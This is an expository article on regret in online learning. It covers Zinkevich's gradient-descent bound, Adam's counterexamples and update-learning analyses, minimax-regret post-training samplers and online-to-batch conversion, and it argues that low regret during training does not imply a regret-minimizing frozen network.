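# Regret minimization in training and in the trained policy

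## Regret, learning rules and fixed policies

Regret, in decision theory and machine learning, is the difference between the loss a decision-maker incurred and the loss that the best alternative in hindsight would have incurred. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed in 1951 to compare an action with the best action available in the same state of the world. The name seems to come from the mathematician John Milnor, and Savage thought it too "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan applied the comparison to repeated games, with a randomized method whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret has since become the main measure of performance in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner receives data one piece at a time and makes each prediction before seeing the outcome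 used to score it.

Neural networks, the functions behind most current AI systems, contain many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first train a network by changing its weights little by little to lower its loss on data, and then deploy it, or put it to use. Two claims link regret to this practice. The first is that training is an online process that minimizes regret. On this view, each setting of the weights is a choice, each batch of data brings a loss, and the total loss stays close to that of the best single setting. Bueler (2022), in the university lecture *Online optimization*, summed this up by saying that good training algorithms "regret less". The second claim is that the trained network, with its weights fixed, also minimizes regret, so that when its actions start to incur losses in use, it shifts towards actions that would have incurred smaller losses.

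Showing that training keeps regret low does not by itself show that the trained network will. The two claims are easy to confuse because both concern the same weights, and a process that keeps regret low seems likely to produce a network that does the same. Some deployed systems also seem to support this inference, since a chatbot that reads a correction will often change its next answer, much as a learner would after a loss.

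Debates about reward involve an inference of the same form. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for what it does, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. TurnTrout, a writer on AI safety, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for a quantity does not by itself produce an optimizer of that quantity. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimize for it. Selection for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, selection for low training loss favours any network that fits the training data, including one that ignores feedback altogether. These are reasons to doubt the inference, but a network might still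 turn out to minimize regret. TurnTrout has since added, about reward and language models, that the question "comes down to empirics".

### The protocol and the formula

Online learning theory describes a game in rounds. Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. The learner picks $x_t$ from a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed choices.
2. The environment reveals a loss function $\ell_t$, which assigns a number to every choice, and the learner pays $\ell_t(x_t)$.
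3. The learner uses this feedback to settle on $x_{t+1}$.

The environment may be an adversary that knows the learner's method and tries to make it fail, so the losses need not come from a fixed distribution. Some limits on the losses are still necessary. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) explains that if losses could be of any size, an adversary could make the first one enormous and shrink all the later ones, and the learner would never recover from the first round. After each round, the learner may see the loss of every possible choice (full information) or only the loss of the choice it made (bandit feedback, named after slot machines).

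After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x).$$

The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss that the best fixed choice, identifiable only in hindsight, would have had on the same sequence. A learning rule is no-regret if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ on every allowed sequence of losses, so that regret per round shrinks to zero or below. Total regret may still keep rising forever. For example, a rule with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is no-regret, but a rule that averages 0.01 more loss per round than the best fixed choice is not.

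The set over which the minimum runs is the comparator class. Here it is $\mathcal{X}$ itself, but it can be smaller, larger or of a different kind. In *Online Meta-Learning*, Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019) study a learner that meets one task after another and may adjust its weights to each task before incurring the loss. Their comparator is a single starting point for the weights that can also be adjusted to each task, which makes it much harder to match than a single unchanging model. How impressive a low regret is therefore depends on the comparator class. For example, if every fixed action is wrong half the time, a learner can be wrong half the time and still have zero regret against those actions.

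### Three rounds with two actions

Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B in each round, and one action has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. A has the loss of 1 in rounds one and three, and B has it in round two. The table shows two learning rules applied to this sequence. Follow-the-leader picks the action with the smaller total loss so far, or A if they are tied. Randomized weighted majority, which Hazan presents, starts each action with a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by $1-\varepsilon$ whenever the action has a loss of 1, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. The example uses $\varepsilon = 0.4$.

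| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Follow-the-leader: pick | Loss | Weighted majority: chance of A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | | 3 | | 1.625 |

The best fixed action is B, with a total loss of 1. Follow-the-leader has a regret of $3 - 1 = 2$, and weighted majority has an expected regret of $1.625 - 1 = 0.625$.

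If the losses keep alternating, follow-the-leader is wrong in every round while each fixed action is wrong in about half of them, so its regret grows like $T/2$. Breaking ties differently would not help. Hazan shows that every deterministic rule for choosing between two discrete actions has this weakness, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict its next choice and assign the loss to it. Randomization removes the weakness. If the best of $N$ actions makes $L$ mistakes, weighted majority makes at most $(1+\varepsilon)L + (\log N)/\varepsilon$ mistakes in expectation. With $\varepsilon$ tuned to the number of rounds, the expected regret stays below $2\sqrt{T \log N}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 167 more mistakes than the best action makes, or fewer than two per hundred rounds.

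A more demanding comparison lets the comparator move. Dynamic regret measures the learner against a sequence $u_1, \ldots, u_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t).$$

*Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) points out that when all the $u_t$ are equal, dynamic regret is ordinary regret against a fixed comparator, also called static regret. In the three-round game, the sequence B, A, B incurs no loss, so the dynamic regret of follow-the-leader against it is 3. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) treats it as well known that no rule can keep dynamic regret sublinear in the worst case. This is true even with two actions, because an adversary can put the loss on whichever action the learner is more likely to pick. The learner then loses at least half a unit per round in expectation, while the sequence of right answers incurs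 no loss.

Regret guarantees are possible again when the comparator $u_t$ moves slowly. The usual measure of its movement is the path length $P_T$, the sum of the distances between each $u_t$ and the one before. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich proved a bound of order $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$ for online gradient descent, a rule that moves its choice a small step in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss. That bound is useful when the path length grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. A later algorithm, Ader, handles path lengths that grow almost as fast as $T$, according to Orabona's account, but neither algorithm helps when the comparator jumps in every round.

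### Why a single choice cannot be no-regret

No-regret is a property of learning rules because its definition covers every allowed sequence. *Regret Circuits* (2018) defines a regret minimizer as a function that takes the history of decisions and losses and returns the next decision, with regret that grows sublinearly. In the 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi contrasts ordinary machine learning, which evaluates a static model after training, with regret analysis, which evaluates the learning algorithm as it runs along a sequence.

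Orabona's opening example shows how much hangs on this. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. Guessing the average of all earlier numbers is a learning rule, and its regret never exceeds $4 + 4\ln T$, whatever the adversary does. That is about 32 after a thousand rounds and about 59 after a million. (The rule is follow-the-leader again. It works here, without any randomness, because guesses can shift gradually and the average of many numbers hardly moves when one more arrives.)

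If someone stops the rule after a thousand rounds, when the average is 0.62, and guesses 0.62 from then on, an adversary can answer with 0 every time. The guess then incurs a loss of 0.38 per round while the best fixed guess, 0, incurs none, so regret after the stop grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Any other fixed guess has the same problem, because it lies at least 1/2 away from either 0 or 1, and an adversary who repeats the farther of the two imposes a regret of at least $T/4$ over $T$ rounds.

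A fixed guess can still do well. It will be hard to beat if the numbers keep averaging 0.62, and "always B" had zero regret in the three-round game above. But a fixed guess's regret depends on how well it matches the losses in a particular sequence. The excellent record of the rule that produced the guess doesn't guarantee that the guess will have low regret on the next sequence.

### Weights, training and deployment

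Training a network has the same structure, with a very long list of numbers in place of the single guess. The course notes UBC's *Optimization*, from the University of British Columbia, write the basic update as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla f(w_t).$$

Here $w_t$ is the vector of all the weights at step $t$, and $f$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla f(w_t)$ measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. Each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice each step uses a fresh batch of examples, so the loss function changes from step to step, as it does in the online game. Gradient descent is then a learning rule that chooses settings of the weights. Whether it is a no-regret rule depends on whether the losses meet certain conditions, which may not hold for real networks.

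When training ends, the developer normally releases one setting of the weights. A network whose weights no longer change is called frozen. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists the split between training and inference (running the finished network) among the differences between deep learning and human learning. The developer keeps the update rule, which is not part of the frozen network, just as the averaging rule was not part of the final guess of 0.62.

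A deployed network takes input, unlike a fixed guess of 0.62, so the analogy between them doesn't rule out the claim about the network. The network's weights determine a policy, a map from what the system observes to what it does. A policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current input. Every round of the two-action game looks the same, so a memoryless policy has to use the same probabilities each time, and its expected regret reaches at least $T/2$ on some sequence. A history-dependent policy also takes in what happened earlier, so it can respond differently to the same situation on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday.

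So frozen weights do not imply fixed behaviour. Weighted majority makes this plain, because the rule itself never changes. If A has lost $M_A$ times and B has lost $M_B$ times, the chance of picking A is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^{M_A}}{(1-\varepsilon)^{M_A} + (1-\varepsilon)^{M_B}}.$$

The formula is the same in every round, and only the counts change. A network with frozen weights that received the two counts and computed this fraction would have the full guarantee of weighted majority. The network needs some way to receive past losses as input, such as an internal memory or, for a language model, the text of the conversation so far.

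Access to the history is not enough to minimize regret either. Follow-the-leader had a complete record of the losses and still chose wrongly all three times. A language model that always outputs its most likely word is deterministic, so in the two-action game an adversary with a copy of the model could predict each choice and make it lose. A history-dependent network minimizes regret only if its weights compute a suitable function of the history, and training may or may not have produced one.

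### Levels at which regret can be measured

A statement about regret must specify the chooser, the choice, the loss and the comparator. There are at least four ways to specify these for AI systems. In Finn and colleagues' work, the learner chooses the model's weights in each round. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to language models that choose actions in repeated decision problems. There, the choice is an action or a set of probabilities over actions, and the weights stay fixed. The other two rows of the table apply the formula to the text that some language models write as they work towards an answer (a reasoning trace) and to the series of models that a developer releases.

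| Level | Chooser | Choice | Loss | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | The training algorithm | A setting of the weights | Loss on the current batch of data | The best single setting for the whole run |
| Deployed interactions | The deployed system, with any memory it has | An action, or probabilities over actions | Cost of that action in use | The best fixed action, or the best policy in a stated class |
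| Blocks of a reasoning trace | The model that writes the trace | The next block of text | A cost assigned to the block, such as a drop in the chance of a correct answer | The best single way of continuing, used at every block |
| Successive released models | The developer | Which model to offer next | Errors or harm while the model is in service | The best single model for the whole period |

The rows differ in how much of what is needed to define regret is already specified. Training already has a loss, because the algorithm needs one to take a step. In deployment the loss is often harder to specify, because users seldom rate how bad an answer was and the system may never receive a signal that it was bad. For a reasoning trace, someone has to decide what counts as a block and how to assign it a loss before regret can be defined, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

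Low regret in one row does not guarantee low regret in another. Training regret adds up the losses of every setting the algorithm passed through, almost none of which will ever be used, while deployment regret concerns the actions that one of those settings later produces. Similarly, a developer who replaces each failing model within a month may have low regret over the series of releases, even if every model repeated the same mistake throughout its time in service.

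## Gradient descent as a regret-minimizing process

The first claim rests on a match between training and the online protocol. The weight vector $w_t$ is the choice in round $t$, and $\ell_t(w_t)$ is the network's average loss on the current batch. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) describe the training of neural networks and large language models this way in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. For some kinds of loss, a short proof shows that gradient descent does nearly as well as the best single setting of the weights on every sequence of batches.

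### The proof for convex losses

The result goes back to Zinkevich's 2003 paper. The version here has a constant step size, as in the restatement by Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*. The allowed weights form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it, and no two points lie more than $D$ apart. Each loss is convex, so its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. The gradient $g_t = \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$ has length at most $G$. The update is

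$$w_{t+1} = \Pi(w_t - \eta g_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the set to the nearest point inside it.

Take any fixed weight vector $u$ in the set and follow the squared distance to it. Moving a point back into a convex set never takes it further from a member of that set, so

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(w_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

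Rearranging gives

$$g_t\cdot(w_t-u) \le \frac{\|w_t-u\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

Convexity now connects this inequality to the losses. A convex function lies above each of its tangents, so

$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u) \le g_t\cdot(w_t-u).$$

Adding up all $T$ rounds, almost all the distances cancel, because each round's final distance is the next round's starting distance. What remains is

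$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u) \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

The step size $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is $DG\sqrt{T}$. Since $u$ was arbitrary, the bound also holds for the best fixed choice in hindsight.

Informally, whenever $w_t$ does worse than $u$, the gradient step moves the weights closer to $u$, apart from a small overshoot. That distance is limited, so the learner cannot keep doing much worse than $u$. If $D = 10$ and $G = 1$, then over 10,000 steps the total regret is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per step. Over a million steps, with a smaller $\eta$, the regret is at most 0.01 per step.

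The proof uses convexity only in the tangent inequality, but without convexity it would establish nothing about the losses. The bound on the domain limits the term $D^2/(2\eta)$, and the bound on the gradients limits $\eta G^2T/2$. The proof makes no assumption about where the batches come from, so it holds whether an adversary chooses them or they come from a shuffled dataset.

If the step size $\eta$ stays fixed while training continues indefinitely, the term $\eta G^2T/2$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound no longer forces average regret to zero. A constant step can still be the better choice when the data keep changing. *Convergence Analyses of Online ADAM Algorithm in Convex Setting* (Fang and Klabjan, 2019) measures regret over every stretch of $T$ consecutive rounds in an endless stream. A constant step of $1/\sqrt{T}$ keeps regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ on every stretch, whereas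 a step that shrinks towards zero eventually becomes too small to follow new data. *Discounted Online Convex Optimization* (2025) has a similar result for discounted regret, in which the weight of each past loss is multiplied by $\lambda$ every round. A constant step of order $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ keeps this regret to order $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the measure covers roughly the last hundred rounds, and the bound is of order ten.

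### What changes in a deep network

The loss of a deep network is not a convex function of its weights. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones usually gives a worse network. If the loss were convex, the average of two equally good settings could not be worse.

A single weight is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose that the loss in every round is

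$$\ell(w) = (w^2-1)^2+0.2w.$$

This curve has a valley near $w = 1$, where the loss is about 0.2, and a deeper one near $w = -1$, where it is about $-0.2$. Gradient descent with small steps from $w = 1.5$ settles in the shallower valley. Its regret then grows by about 0.4 per round, even though there is no adversary and the loss function never changes. The gradient is zero at the bottom of this valley, so the tangent inequality would imply that no other weight has a lower loss, but weights near $w = -1$ do.

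Real networks can have the same problem. Heilman and Mohanty survey earlier work, including proofs that gradient methods such as Adam can, with high probability, fail to reach the lowest possible loss in shallow networks built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through). Fang and Klabjan do prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for a two-layer ReLU network, but under narrow conditions. The proof requires that training start close to a point with zero gradient and that the angle between each input and the current error in the weights stay away from a right angle. A developer has no obvious way to ensure the second condition.

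The assumptions that the weights and gradients are bounded are easier to approximate. Most training runs place no hard limit on the weights, but the weights move only a finite distance in a finite run. Many runs clip gradients, shrinking any that exceed a set length. GPT-3's developers clipped at a length of 1. Clipping limits the step size, but if the loss were convex, the proof would then bound a reweighted regret, in which the batches with the steepest gradients count for less.

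Developers often train on the same data for several full passes, called epochs. The convex proof still applies when batches repeat, since it covers every sequence, but low regret becomes weaker evidence of learning. During the first pass, the loss on each batch is measured on examples the network has not yet trained on. From the second pass onwards, the network has already trained on every example, so a low loss may come from memorization. Repetition also undermines the usual method of turning a regret bound into a guarantee for one network, because that method relies on fresh examples.

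### Regret over updates

Gradient methods can't in general keep regret against the best weights small, so researchers have looked for a weaker quantity that these methods can provably keep small. The usual target is a stationary point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. Elad Hazan and co-authors proposed local regret in 2017, and Cutkosky and colleagues write that it can be used to find approximate stationary points of smooth objectives. Local regret adds up the squared gradients of recent losses at the learner's current weights. It doesn't compare those weights with any others, so a learner at the bottom of the shallow valley has zero local regret.

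A training loss is smooth if its gradient changes gradually. Networks with ReLUs violate this because their training loss has kinks. Cutkosky and colleagues handle both kinks and non-convexity by having the online learner choose an update $\Delta_n$ rather than a weight vector, so the weights become $w_n = w_{n-1}+\Delta_n$. Training then computes the gradient $g_n$ at a random point on the line between $w_{n-1}$ and $w_n$, and the learner's loss is $g_n\cdot\Delta_n$.

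The random point makes this charge exact on average. Averaging the slope along a path and multiplying by its length gives the total change in height, so if $F$ is the overall training loss,

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_n)-F(w_{n-1})] = \mathbb{E}[g_n\cdot\Delta_n].$$

The learner's total loss is therefore the expected change in the training loss. Since $g_n\cdot\Delta_n$ is linear in $\Delta_n$, it is convex, so the proof for online gradient descent applies to the choice of updates even though $F$ is not convex.

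Adding and subtracting a comparison update $u_n$ at each of $M$ steps gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_M)] = F(w_0)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{M}g_n\cdot(\Delta_n-u_n)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{M}g_n\cdot u_n.$$

The sum with $\Delta_n-u_n$ is the learner's regret. To make use of the equation, Cutkosky and colleagues divide the run into $K$ blocks of $T$ updates. Within each block, the comparator is one repeated move of length $D$ in the direction opposite to the block's average gradient. ($D$ now limits the length of a single update, and the weights themselves can travel any distance.) If the average gradient in a block were large, repeating this move would have lowered the loss a great deal. But the loss cannot fall below its minimum $F^*$, and a learner with low regret does nearly as well as the repeated move. Most blocks must therefore have small average gradients. With online gradient descent restarted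 at each block, the average length over the blocks is at most

$$\frac{F(w_0)-F^*}{DKT}+\frac{G}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates.

The method finds a $(\delta,\varepsilon)$-stationary point, meaning that the gradients at some set of points within distance $\delta$ of it average to a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}\delta^{-1}$ gradient evaluations, compared with $\varepsilon^{-4}\delta^{-1}$ for the best earlier method, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires eight times as many evaluations instead of sixteen. Cutkosky and colleagues also prove that, for a broad range of $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, no method using only gradients can improve on this rate. The algorithm looks much like ordinary training with momentum (steps that carry over part of the previous step) and clipping, except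 that it computes the gradient at a random point.

Later work has extended the method. *Improving Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion for Smooth Optimization via Double Optimism* (2025) treats smooth losses and replaces the random point with the midpoint of each step, which introduces a small approximation error. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) handles weights that must stay inside a convex set. Its learner chooses destinations around a starting point that stays fixed within each block, and the next block starts from one of those destinations, picked at random.

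These guarantees are much weaker than the convex one. They compare the learner with the best single move repeated throughout each block, starting from the point training has already reached, so a run stuck in the shallow valley still satisfies them.

### Adam's two broken proofs

Most large networks train with Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, or with a close relative. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight,

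$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

and moves the weight by $-\alpha_tm_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$. The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages forget, $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients have recently been large takes smaller steps relative to those gradients.

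The paper that introduced Adam claimed that Adam's average regret goes to zero on convex losses. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof and gave a counterexample with a single weight $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is $-x$ in most rounds, but once every $c$ rounds it is $cx$. Over a full cycle the losses add up to $x$, so the best fixed choice is $-1$, but Adam drifts to $+1$, the worst choice.

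A cycle of three rounds, which Heilman and Mohanty use, is short enough to compute by hand. Let the slopes be 2.1, $-1$ and $-1$, and take $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.5$. After many cycles the running averages settle into a repeating pattern, and the moves, in units of the step size, are these:

| Round in the cycle | Slope | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Adam's move | Gradient descent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
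| 1 | 2.1 | 1.72 | −1.22 | −2.1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.41 | +0.71 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.22 | +0.82 | +1 |
| Total | 0.1 | | +0.31 | −0.1 |

The large slope raises $v_t$ immediately, which shrinks the step that slope causes. By the time the smaller slopes arrive, $v_t$ has partly decayed, so their steps are shrunk less. Gradient descent moves slowly towards $-1$, but Adam moves towards $+1$, where it loses about 0.067 more per round than the best fixed choice, indefinitely.

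Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed a fix called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest $v_t$ so far, so that one large gradient permanently reduces later steps. They gave a regret bound for it, but Fang and Klabjan found a flaw in that proof as well and gave a different proof, with a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. AMSGrad has the better guarantee, but Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used.

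The 2018 counterexample required $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, and its large slope had to grow as the averages decayed more slowly. Heilman and Mohanty remove both restrictions. For any fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, they construct a sequence of linear losses, whose slopes have magnitudes between 1 and 3, on which Adam's average regret stays above zero. They prove the same for AdamW, the variant used to train Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, and for the newer optimizer Muon. For Adam, the result also holds when the slopes come in random order, which is closer to the random sampling of batches in training.

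Adam is not a no-regret rule for choosing weights, but Heilman and Mohanty's example gives little reason to expect bad training runs. They fix the settings first and then find losses on which Adam fails, whereas other researchers have shown that someone who knows the losses can choose settings with which Adam converges. The failure can also be tiny. With the values GPT-3's developers used, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that the three-round example works only if the large slope exceeds 2 by less than about 0.003, and average regret per round is then below 0.002.

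### Adam as a learner of updates

A better account of why Adam works came from treating its updates as the choices. Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*, start from follow-the-regularized-leader. Like follow-the-leader, this rule picks the choice that would have been best so far, but it adds a penalty for large choices, which keeps it from swinging between extremes. With linear losses and a squared penalty, the pick is simply the negative sum of past gradients multiplied by a step size. Ahn and colleagues scale that step size by the magnitude of past gradients and give older gradients exponentially less weight. For each weight in the network, the result is

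$$\Delta_t=-\alpha_t\,\frac{A_t}{\sqrt{B_t}},\qquad A_t=\beta_1A_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad B_t=\beta_2B_{t-1}+g_t^2,$$

where both running sums start at zero. Apart from constant factors, which $\alpha_t$ can absorb, this is Adam's update without $\epsilon$ and a correction for the first few steps.

The discounting matters because the best direction to move changes during training. A learner that adds up all past gradients equally competes well with one fixed direction but changes direction too slowly. Ahn and colleagues construct a two-dimensional problem in which the best update barely changes over the run, and measure dynamic regret against it. A learner that uses only the latest gradient, as plain gradient descent does, has regret of at least $T-3$. One that adds up all past gradients without discounting has regret of at least $(T-3)/2$. With discounting tuned to the length of the run, regret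 is only of order $T^{2/3}$.

They also ran a small experiment designed to resemble this problem. It trained a classifier with 100 weights, and each example affected only one of them. Plain gradient descent progressed slowly, because each weight moved only when its own example came up. Adam without discounting did well until some weights overshot their targets, and then kept pushing them the wrong way. Adam with discounting avoided both problems. The experiment supports their explanation of what momentum and discounting do, but because it was designed around that explanation, it cannot show how much the explanation accounts for in large networks.

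These results are compatible with the counterexamples because they use a different comparison and different assumptions. Heilman and Mohanty compare Adam's weights with the best fixed weights over an infinite run, with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ held constant. Ahn and colleagues compare Adam's updates with a slowly changing sequence of updates, and let the discount depend on the length of the run. An optimizer can change its updates quickly enough to keep finding downhill directions and still end up at the wrong end of an interval.

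The original analysis covered only the special case in which $\beta_1$ equals $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. GPT-3's settings do not fit it, since $\beta_1$ was 0.9 and $\sqrt{0.95}$ is about 0.97. *How to Set $\beta_1, \beta_2$ in Adam* (2025) derives bounds on discounted regret for other settings. *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction with Applications to Curved Losses and Adam* (2026) gives convergence guarantees on non-convex, non-smooth losses for a flexible range of settings, using the standard form of Adam's momentum. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the approach to gradient estimates that are occasionally enormous. In the non-convex setting, these analyses still lead to approximate stationary points, as the analysis by Cutkosky and colleagues did.

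### Dynamic minimax regret in post-training

Regret is now also used to design methods for post-training, the further training that turns a general language model into a useful assistant. Post-training mixes data from several sources, such as mathematics problems, code and examples of following instructions, and a model can improve on average while staying weak on one of them. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) frames this as a problem with two decision-makers. At each step, a sampler chooses one of $K$ sources, and an optimizer updates the weights using a batch from it. The sampler receives only the loss on that batch, so its information about the other sources goes out of date as the model changes.

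If $\mu_k(w)$ is the expected loss on source $k$, the regret that they want to limit is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_k\mu_k(w_t)-T\max_k\mu_k(w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the fixed weight vector with the lowest possible worst-source loss. "Dynamic" refers to the worst source, which may be a different one at every step. The comparator $w^*$ never moves.

Their sampler keeps a discounted average of each source's recent losses and adds a bonus that grows while a source goes unsampled. It then picks the source with the highest total. The optimizer is online gradient descent. Zang and colleagues show that the regret is at most the optimizer's regret on the sampled sources plus the sampler's shortfall from failing to pick the worst source. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the combined bound is

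$$\frac{1}{\eta}+\eta T+\eta^{1/3}K^{1/3}T.$$

The terms $1/\eta$ and $\eta T$ come from the proof for online gradient descent. The last term accounts for the effect of outdated information, which grows with the step size because larger steps change the model more between one look at a source and the next. The best step size is $K^{-1/4}T^{-3/4}$, much smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives regret of order $K^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. Halving the average regret therefore takes sixteen times as many steps, compared with four times for online gradient descent. Zang and colleagues also give a lower bound of the same order for any method with the same limited feedback.

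The theorem assumes that every source's loss is convex in the weights, and Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover non-convex losses. They also assume that the weights stay in a bounded region and that losses change gradually during training. Gradual change is plausible because losses and rewards in their logs moved little from step to step, even though the worst source changed an average of 20 to 41 times per thousand steps, depending on the type of training.

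The experiments used a different procedure from the one in the theorem. Zang and colleagues used AdamW to train a small set of added weights (LoRA), and their sampler had extra smoothing and forced exploration. They limited training to a single pass so that every batch would be fresh, as the theory requires. They tested models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights and measured each finished model's accuracy on whichever source or test it did worst on, rather than regret.

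The method had the best worst-case accuracy in five of the six main comparisons, which covered imitation of example answers, learning from preferences and reinforcement learning. The most carefully controlled result comes from preference training of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, repeated with three random seeds. Worst-source accuracy averaged 79.3%, compared with 76.8% for uniform sampling, and the method took almost no extra time. However, the method can lower average performance. When a 7-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on example answers, its worst accuracy rose from 27.2% to 28.5%, but its average fell from 39.4% to 37.9%.

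These gains are useful, and regret analysis helped produce the method. But the accuracies do not test the regret bound, which does not apply to the networks in the experiments. Even where the bound holds, it concerns the sampling and optimization procedure and does not imply that the finished model will choose its answers to keep regret low.

### How far the claim holds

Gradient descent provably minimizes regret when the losses are convex, the weights and gradients are bounded, and the step size is suitable. Some real training meets the convexity condition, such as training only the last layer of a classifier with the standard classification loss while the other layers stay frozen.

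When a whole network trains on batches drawn at random from a fixed dataset, its regret per step over a long run is roughly its average training loss minus the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach. No regret then means that the average training loss approaches the global minimum. No general theorem guarantees this for deep networks, but individual runs can come close. If the loss cannot be negative and the network eventually fits its training set almost perfectly, a long enough run will have a small average loss and therefore a small average regret.

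This check isn't possible for a language model, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest loss that the model's weights could achieve. But a developer could run the final weights on every batch from the training run and subtract their total loss from the total incurred during training. The difference would be a lower limit on the regret, since other weights might have done better than the final ones.

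Researchers' proofs about non-convex training concern the updates, and they apply to algorithms that compute gradients at random points along each step or meet other technical conditions. An ordinary AdamW run computes its gradients at the current weights and keeps $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ fixed regardless of the run's length. Describing such a run as regret minimization is an interpretation. It has helped researchers explain momentum and design samplers, but it does not establish that the weights did nearly as well as the best fixed weights would have.

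## What a single frozen network inherits from training

A regret bound applies to the whole sequence of weight settings that training passes through, but a developer usually releases only one. Online-to-batch conversion is the standard way to get a guarantee for a single setting. In 1989 Nick Littlestone proposed testing each setting from an online run on separate data. In 1995 David Helmbold and Manfred Warmuth showed that a setting picked at random from the run has low expected loss even without such tests. *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms* (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) added bounds that hold with high probability. All these results assume that the batches are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which the regret proof does not require.

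### Turning regret into expected loss

Let $L(w)$ be the expected loss of the weights $w$ on a new batch, and let $u$ be any fixed setting. Training settles on $w_t$ before batch $t$ arrives. That batch is therefore as new to $w_t$ as any batch it could meet after release, and $\ell_t(w_t)$ has the same expectation as $L(w_t)$. The same is true of $\ell_t(u)$ and $L(u)$, so adding up the rounds gives

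$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L(w_t)-L(u)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)\big)\le\mathbb{E}[R_T].$$

If the losses are convex, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses. Writing $\bar w$ for the average of $w_1,\ldots,w_T$ and dividing by $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\bar w)]-L(u)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T}.$$

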